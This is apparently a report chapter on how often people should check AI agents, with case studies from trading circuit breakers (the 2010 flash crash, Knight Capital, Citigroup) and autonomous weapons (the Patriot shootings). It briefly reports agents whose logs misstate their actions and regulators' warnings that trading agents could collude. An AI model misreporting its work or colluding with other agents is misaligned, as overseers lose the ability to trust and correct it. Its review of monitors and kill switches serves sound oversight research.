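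An approach older than Young's allows for losses other than time. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, considered a supervisor who looks at a process from time to time and resets the controls using the best information available. His procedure finds the wait between looks that maximises a payoff defined by the analyst. It uses a Bayesian technique to estimate, before each look, how much looking is likely to improve the next decision. This suits a process that drifts gradually, where there may be no single error to find. Applying it to AI agents is difficult because somebody would have to put a value on each kind of harm.

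People don't necessarily choose good intervals by instinct. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal at their own pace and compared them with the best possible strategy. The participants tended to avoid long intervals even when long intervals were best. But that was a laboratory task with constant feedback, and a busy office worker whose agent has behaved well for weeks could easily check too rarely instead.

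### A test of checkpoints with people

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, including planning a trip, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. For most of the tasks, people checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. A common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case the log recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July.

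People dealt with errors in much the same way each time:

1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and read through the steps until they found the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials included the first step, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials, people failed to identify an error. In some of the Overcooked trials, they noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it.

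Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to call the user. It assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong, and that confirming a step settles all the earlier ones. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m − 1)]

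"Best" means the expected time for the rest of the task if the remaining checks are in the best places. The second term covers the case with no error, and the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could be. A computer solves this backwards from the final step, where there is always a check.

In one worked example, a task has five steps. The agent gets each of the first two right 70% of the time and each of the others 85% to 90%. The model assigns a penalty of one unit to every check or repeated step. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are further apart where the agent is more reliable, which isn't possible with a fixed interval.

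The main test had 48 participants from a university. Each supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and planted its mistakes. The model used an assumed accuracy for the agent of 87.5% to 93% per step, depending on the task, over 8 to 16 steps. At those rates, an agent would complete about a third of tasks without an error.

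Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.70 seconds with a check at the end, so intermediate checks reduced the time by 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at, and the agent had less to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference.

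Most of the time saved came from catching early mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

The 13.54% saving probably overstates what users of a good agent would gain. Every task in the main comparison contained a mistake, and when an agent makes none, extra checks only add time. Agents have also become more reliable than those Zhou and colleagues used to set their error rates. The model can allow for this by scheduling fewer checks, but the size of the saving would change. Participants compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps.

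Zhou and colleagues did not test harm outside the task, which is the largest gap for human oversight. The whole environment was simulated and the only possible loss was time, so the agent could not lose money, expose private data or hurt a bystander. Most participants (83%) agreed that intermediate checks helped to prevent harmful errors, but this was an opinion in a survey. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model in future, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

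### Should checks be evenly spaced?

The large savings from catching early mistakes suggest checking more often at the start. Luo and Ding (2026) reach the same conclusion with a mathematical model in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. They assume that a person can check a fixed number of times, that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later checks take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the gaps between checks in the best schedule stay the same or widen. If later checks take no more effort than early ones, the best gaps are nearly equal, so the reason to check more often at the start in this model is that early checks take less effort.

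Their experiments fit this, though AI models played the human's part. In the first, an agent wrote a section of a research paper in ten stages. Across 40 papers, average quality was 5.06 out of 10 with checks after stages 1, 4 and 9, 5.05 with checks after stages 7, 8 and 9, and 3.93 with no checks. The first two scores are nearly equal, but the late checks required 60% more reading. In the second experiment, which used ten web pages, late checks gave clearly worse pages. Evenly spaced checks did almost as well as the best early schedule in both experiments, so the strongest result is that some checking is better than none.

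No schedule fixed in advance will suit every run. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automated monitor that inspected a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent solved 24% of the tasks it had failed without monitoring when it was checked every 3 steps, and 14% when it was checked every 15. The interval made little difference on tasks it had solved without monitoring. Frequent checks help most in runs that are going badly, but the overseer doesn't know beforehand which runs those will be. The overseer can start with short gaps, widen them while the work looks sound and shorten them again as soon as a problem appears. An agent that deploys its code in the final step still needs a check just before deployment.

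### How many agents can one person run?

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper, define "neglect time" as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. "Interaction effort" is roughly the time the person spends on it each time. The number of robots that one person can run is the "fan-out":

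fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

If an agent can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can oversee, is (20 + 4) ÷ 4, or 6. The person spends 4 minutes on each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes are up.

That only works if the agents take turns perfectly. If all six need help at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes before the person looks at it. In a more typical case, the two times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 4 minutes, and an agent that needs help waits for it. By standard queueing theory, an agent that asks for help will then find the person busy about 70% of the time, and the average wait will be nearly 6 minutes. With three agents, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half.

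The wait counts towards intervention latency. If the agents stop while they wait, the firm loses only time. If they carry on at 10 actions a minute, a 6-minute wait adds 60 actions to each agent's exposure. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a compromise for several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with an unanswered question continues with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. It can also search for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds it.

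Olsen and Goodrich expected one person to manage fewer robots in practice than the formula gives. A person who runs more robots has to remember what each one is doing, so every interaction takes longer. They suggest giving someone more robots than she can handle and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. A firm could easily repeat this test with agents.

Fan-out measures productivity, so a high number doesn't mean the supervision is safe. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, and its measured performance looks excellent until it has to turn round. They also note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, but they treat the slowdown as a drawback because the robot gets less done. An overseer worried about exposure may prefer the slower robot.

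### The case for deliberate pacing

A firm can ask which decisions should wait for a person instead of how many minutes should pass between checks. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues argue for this in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026). They distinguish speed, or output per unit of time, from pace, or how that speed is distributed over time. An agent might write code at full speed for an hour and then stop until someone has approved its choice of database. Deliberate pacing means planning such stops so that people have a real chance to understand and influence the work.

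They argue against late checks because later work builds on choices nobody has examined. Suppose an agent picks a software library and then writes the components and tests that rely on it. By the time a developer sees the result, rejecting the library means throwing out most of the work. She can still say no, but she has a strong reason not to. Zhou and colleagues' model includes the time needed to redo the work, but not the pressure to accept a choice she would have refused an hour earlier.

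Checks can also come too early. Before the agent has explored the problem, the developer may not have enough information to judge its plan, so her approval would mean little. The best time to check is when she knows enough to decide and can still change the outcome easily. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes one way to find that time. After reading a plan it intends to carry out, the agent looks for important choices that are still unclear and asks the user about them before starting the work that depends on them. This method is weak if the agent's judgment is in doubt, because it relies on the agent to recognise which choices matter.

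Reichel and colleagues don't claim that slower is always better. Frequent interruptions take up attention and may improve nothing, and some work is easy to review afterwards. They have no experimental results yet. Their paper draws on 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature, and most assume that developers write the code themselves. Those developers had time to think while they typed, but an agent can finish the code before anyone has thought about it. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review after the fact. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that checks can come too early is supported only by argument, while Zhou and colleagues' results give some support to the claim that late checks cause significant problems.

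## Do trading circuit breakers give people back the time they need?

High-frequency trading firms run programs that place, change and cancel orders within thousandths or even millionths of a second. Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same thing at slightly different prices and earn the difference. They usually hold what they buy only briefly. According to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* by Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), algorithms of all kinds handled 92% of the shares traded in the US in 2019.

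Nobody can approve orders at that pace, so exchanges and regulators have developed rules that stop trading automatically. These rules have now been tested in several real emergencies.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction of the crash that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

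Share prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program had a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. A similar sale earlier in the year had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Shortly after 2:45, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. By then, buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

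At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Investors often leave "stop orders", which sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next stop order. The rule halts trading when a chain of these sales is about to move the price too far. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to recover.

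Five seconds is about twice the average time drivers take to retake control of an automated car. It is much too short to work out why a market is collapsing, and few people can have done anything useful in that time. The pause seems to have worked by interrupting a chain reaction between trading programs, but one case is weak evidence for this, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

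The recovery was also incomplete at first. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later said the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

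Individual stocks had no equivalent pause across all exchanges, but many trading firms had their own, which stopped their systems when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much the firm stood to lose and whether exchanges might cancel some of the trades later. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. A few large companies' shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40.

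Later that month the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on a limit to how far a single stock's price could move before trading in it paused.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Market-wide pauses are little help when one firm's program goes wrong on an otherwise ordinary day. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail.

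Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders now activated it. The function split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders.

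In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. That is an average of about 89,000 trades and $10 million a minute. The loss came from the unwanted positions Knight was left with, so it can't be assigned to particular minutes. But at the average rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

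Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account with the positions had a limit of $2 million. Knight finished with positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed that limit in less than a second. However, Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, even though one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

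Before the faulty orders began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function by name. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had 89 minutes to prevent the whole loss. The faulty orders stopped about 134 minutes after the first email. That gives a time margin of roughly 0.7, and nobody acted on the emails for two-thirds of the latency.

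When staff did respond, they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This switched on the old function there too, so more customer orders set off runaway trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Unlike repairing the system, disconnecting it would not have required staff to diagnose the fault.

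Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Price swings that end before anyone can react

Both failures lasted long enough for people to notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) studied much shorter ones. They looked for crashes and spikes in which a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

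They thought these events became more frequent at the shortest durations because people could no longer take part, leaving only programs competing with each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), puts the change at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes. It argues that protection has to come from the trading rules because nobody controls a market in real time.

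Henrichs and colleagues doubt that fast programs are the main cause. Using nearly the same definition, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US stocks. About half of the increase came on 28 January 2021, during a scramble to buy shares that other investors had bet against. There were 492 events that day, 444 of them in American Airlines.

Henrichs and colleagues noticed that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen before an event, and that the largest jumps came with little trading. This suggests that many events happen when few orders are waiting, so one moderately sized order can move the price a long way. A human trader can cause such a move as easily as a program can. They didn't have complete data on waiting orders and don't rule out other mechanisms.

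The cause matters if a regulator wants to prevent these swings, but a person could not stop one in either case. When Henrichs and colleagues extended the limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds, they found less than 12% more events. Nearly all the swings were therefore over before an average driver would have responded to a take-over request. A person could still deal with the aftermath, because most prices stayed close to their extreme for the next 50 to 100 trades. Most of the swings are fairly small, so they are better evidence of the limits of human supervision than of the size of the danger.

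### Which safeguards need a person?

US and EU rules now protect markets with several layers of safeguards. The US figures below are for normal trading hours. The EU measures come from Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Automatic response | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check (US) | An order breaks a price, size or capital limit, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's system rejects it | Set the limits beforehand and review them |
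| Execution throttle (EU) | A strategy has run a set number of times | The system switches itself off | Decide whether to switch it on again |
| Real-time alert (EU) | A program trades in an unexpected way | Staff receive an alert within five seconds | Work out what is wrong and respond |
| Kill function (EU) | A firm declares an emergency | The firm's unexecuted orders are withdrawn | Decide to use it |
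| Price band (US) | A stock reaches a limit, 5% from its recent average for most large companies | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | Revise orders before trading reopens |
| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes | Reassess prices, risks and debts |
| Market closure (US) | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the day | Prepare for the next day |

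Pre-trade checks are the only layer that can prevent the first bad order. In the US they fall under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke. It requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders, including duplicates, and orders that would put a customer or the broker over a set financial limit. People oversee these controls on a much slower timescale than that of the orders. They set the limits and review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply.

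The EU's alert and kill function do depend on somebody reacting. The regulation requires the alert to arrive within five seconds but requires staff only to respond in a timely manner. It therefore limits equipment latency but sets no number for the time people take to understand and decide. At Knight's average trading rate, an alert that took the full five seconds would have arrived after about 7,400 trades. A kill function would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, since it cancels only orders that have not yet gone through.

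The execution throttle is a checkpoint triggered by a count. The program stays off unless a designated employee lets it continue. This is a safer default than Knight's, where the system kept trading until somebody found a way to stop it.

### What people do while trading is stopped

During a five-minute pause in one stock, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange collects the orders and publishes an estimated reopening price. It then reopens the stock with an auction that fills all matching orders at one price. Traders can use the pause to look for news, check whether a program has malfunctioned and decide what they are still willing to pay.

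A 15-minute market-wide halt also gives brokers time to phone customers and ask for more money to cover their losses, and gives risk managers time to add up positions across several trading desks. These jobs take minutes and don't require people to keep pace with the machines, so they are a much better use of people than approving individual orders.

A pause is useful only if people can learn something during it. On 24 August 2015 US shares fell by about 5% within minutes of the opening, and price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares but trades like a single share. Traders normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The five-minute pauses gave them enough time to think, but many of the underlying shares had not opened or had paused, so traders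 couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, and some paused repeatedly. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a pause.

### When a halt makes people hurry

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits, the second less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it fell 5% soon after the opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days.

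Many investors apparently decided during the 15-minute halt to sell before the market closed. They had good reason to hurry, because a further fall of only two percentage points would close it.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to explain this "magnet effect". Suppose an investor borrows $100 to buy $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell as prices fall and repay the loan. If trading halts and the shares reopen at less than half what she paid, she can't repay all of it. She and other investors who have borrowed therefore want to reduce their debt before a halt begins. They have to sell to people who are more pessimistic about the shares and will pay less. The price drops closer to the level that triggers a halt, which gives everyone still in debt a stronger reason to sell.

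Chen and colleagues' model predicts that prices become much more volatile and trading surges as a halt approaches, and they found evidence of both in market data. In the model, a circuit breaker leaves investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, but it can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

Greenwald and Stein (1991) made an older argument for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. In a crash, traders don't know what price they will get when their order goes through. Buyers who think shares are cheap may stay away for that reason alone. A halt lets them see how many people want to sell, so they can offer a price with more confidence.

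Supporters of circuit breakers can also point to March 2020, when fears about the pandemic set off the US market-wide halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The S&P 500 finished those days between about 5% and 12% down and never reached the second limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market and recommended keeping the same limits and the 15-minute duration. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. But a strong magnet effect would probably have pushed the index to the second limit at least once, as happened in China.

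The design probably explains some of the difference. The US limits are six percentage points apart, so trading can resume without an immediate risk of another halt. China's limits were two points apart, a gap the index could cover in minutes.

Pauses in single stocks have a mixed record too. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders work out a better price and tended to break short-term trends. But volatility rose afterwards, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened, and they found no "cooling-off" effect. On this evidence, a halt can give people time to reach a better-informed price without reliably calming them.

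### A warning with 711 lines

A person can also cause a safeguard to fail. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered 58 million as the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority described the sequence in their May 2024 notices. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of the basket. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up listing 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible unless he scrolled down. He could dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest, and he did. A trading program then sold $1.4 billion of the shares in portions across Europe before he cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after the mistake. Share prices in several countries fell sharply for a short time. The regulators fined the bank £61.6 million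 in total.

Formally, a human was in the loop, since part of the order waited for his approval. He had as long as he liked to read the warnings, but a list of 711 was a poor way to show him that the order was thousands of times too large. Approval fatigue may have contributed, although the official account covers a single mistake and doesn't show how often he had dismissed such pop-ups before.

The regulators criticised the bank for lacking a hard block, a limit the trader could not override, which would have rejected the entire basket. They also found that its staff escalated alerts too slowly once the shares were selling. Overrides are useful when a limit is too cautious, but nobody at Citigroup needed to be able to sell $444 billion of shares by clicking through a pop-up. A firm could allow overrides for moderately large orders, require a second person's approval for bigger ones and permit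 none above an absolute limit.

### Regulators on AI trading agents in 2026

Most trading algorithms follow fairly narrow instructions, such as the 9% rule in 2010, whereas an AI agent could choose and revise its own strategy. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Traders also think trading agents are a long way off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they also have an interest in protecting their jobs. Breeden warned that the situation could change quickly.

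Her main worry about trading is that many agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a crisis worse. She asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought that having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of what makes agents herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had already told Parliament about such tests when it denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

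Herding would be hard for the existing safeguards to handle. A firm's internal limits work well when its own program goes wrong, as Knight's did. But if 50 firms' agents all sell moderate amounts at once, each may stay within its limits while the market collapses. And if their safeguards switch them all off together, buyers could disappear as they did in 2010.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among experts the Bank consults about how agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to work as intended. Some members also feared that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. For example, if a market maker's agent were supplying most of the buy orders for a stock, shutting it down would remove those orders when they are most needed.

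The warnings became more frequent in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee looked at what might happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information or interact with each other (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. In the same week, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer agents for financial services.

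These are mostly warnings about what could happen, and a market crash caused by AI agents is not among the evidence for them.

### What carries over to other AI agents

Some lessons from trading apply to almost any fast agent. A limit is far more useful if it can stop the agent than if it only appears on a screen. Staff need permission to disconnect a system before they understand the fault, and a rule for when to do so. Some actions should be impossible to approve with a click. After an automatic stop, a person should decide when the agent restarts.

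It is harder to find something for a circuit breaker to measure in an AI agent's work than in a market. Everyone in a market sees the same price, and a 7% fall means the same thing to all of them. An agent that handles email or maintains a database has no equivalent. A firm can count the messages the agent sends, the files it deletes or the money it spends, and halt the agent when a count gets unusually high. This would catch an agent that deletes 10,000 files but not one that sends a single confidential file to the wrong person.

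Pre-trade checks have a similar advantage, because software can compare an order's price and size with limits almost instantly. Whether an agent should run a command, however, may depend on who asked for it and what else is on the computer. Another program can assess that, but it will make mistakes that a simple numerical check would not.

Exchanges are also well placed to halt trading, because almost every order in a US stock has to pass through a broker, and brokers and exchanges follow common rules. An AI agent, by contrast, may use dozens of unrelated websites and services, so switching it off in one place may leave a task running in another.

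Exchanges can sometimes reverse the damage as well, by cancelling trades. They cancelled more than 20,000 after the 2010 crash, which in effect extended the intervention window until after the market had closed. But traders can't count on this. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Nasdaq let the trades in its Nordic markets stand after Citigroup's mistake. Exchanges are reluctant to cancel because the person on the other side of a trade may have done nothing wrong and may already have acted on it. An agent's overseer would face the same difficulty in reversing a payment that the recipient has spent.

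## Can a person supervise a weapon that acts in seconds?

A missile strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone, whereas an exchange can sometimes cancel a bad trade. For decades, armed forces have nevertheless used weapons that pick targets and fire by themselves, mainly to defend ships and bases. Some attacks arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, so military policy has had to set out when it is enough for a person to monitor the weapon.

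The best-known policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought it revised the policy without radically changing it. The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that they needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

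### What the US directive requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, says the phrase refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. An officer who switches on an automatic gun for one night to protect one base could therefore meet the standard without approving any individual shot.

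The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What a person can do once it is active | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Often nothing after launch | A homing missile sent after one particular aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the engagement | A ship's gun in automatic mode |
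| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | A munition that circles an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects |

A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised one has a human on the loop. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, but the group must be specific, such as one formation of tanks. A weapon that accepted an instruction as general as "any tank of this model" would count as autonomous.

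The definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes close to requiring a time margin above 1, because the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The directive gives no number of seconds and no method for calculating one. It also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, which can act faster than any gun.

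Weapons must also finish their engagements within a period and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a munition to look for radars in one valley for 30 minutes. If it finds none in that time, it may not carry on into the next valley by itself. This requirement works as a checkpoint that the weapon triggers, although the directive leaves the length of the period to the weapon's users.

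Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before forces start using them. The officials check, among other things, that operators can understand the controls and that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

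Outsiders can't tell how much difference the review makes. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. Asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. The reviews may have been secret, or the exemptions may have covered every weapon that the armed forces wanted.

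### When watching replaces approval

One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must target equipment, such as missiles or drones, not people. They still need testing, legal review and trained operators.

The exemption exists because a person may not have time to approve each shot. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from a radar at 20 metres until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 30 seconds. If eight of the faster missiles appeared together, a person approving each shot would have less than four seconds per missile, even if the radar identified them instantly and the defending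 missiles needed no time to reach them. An attack in which the defenders could stop any one missile but don't have time to stop them all is called a saturation attack.

Supervision doesn't give the operator more time. If one of those eight dots is a friendly aircraft, she still has at most 30 seconds to notice. If she is too slow, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire and the ship may be hit, while a supervised weapon fires and may hit the friendly aircraft.

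The directive explicitly accepts some of the second risk. Its glossary defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. That seems right for a ship with 300 people aboard and a missile on the way. The argument is weaker for an exemption added in the 2023 version, which covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels. When no crew is aboard, waiting too long means losing equipment and perhaps a mission, while firing too soon could still kill a pilot.

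### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

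A UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had formally approved the shot, but much of what they needed to know was missing:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide and not just those Iraq might have.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
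- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the crew had no way to know that.
- Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, and much less on recognising false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. But the crew believed they could not wait, because a missile that homes in on radars would have been heading for them.

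On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The battery's screens had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer may have thought that firing would take a separate decision, but in automatic mode the order to ready the launchers was enough.

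The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a summary published in 2005. The batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with great success. They operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach was meant for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties.

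Even a very accurate classifier is dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose the software mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and every flight passes a Patriot battery. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so almost a third of its alerts would be false. If there were 900 missiles and the same number of flights, more than 99% of its alerts would be correct. An operator who had learned to trust the software in exercises full of simulated missiles would therefore have trusted its alerts too much in Iraq.

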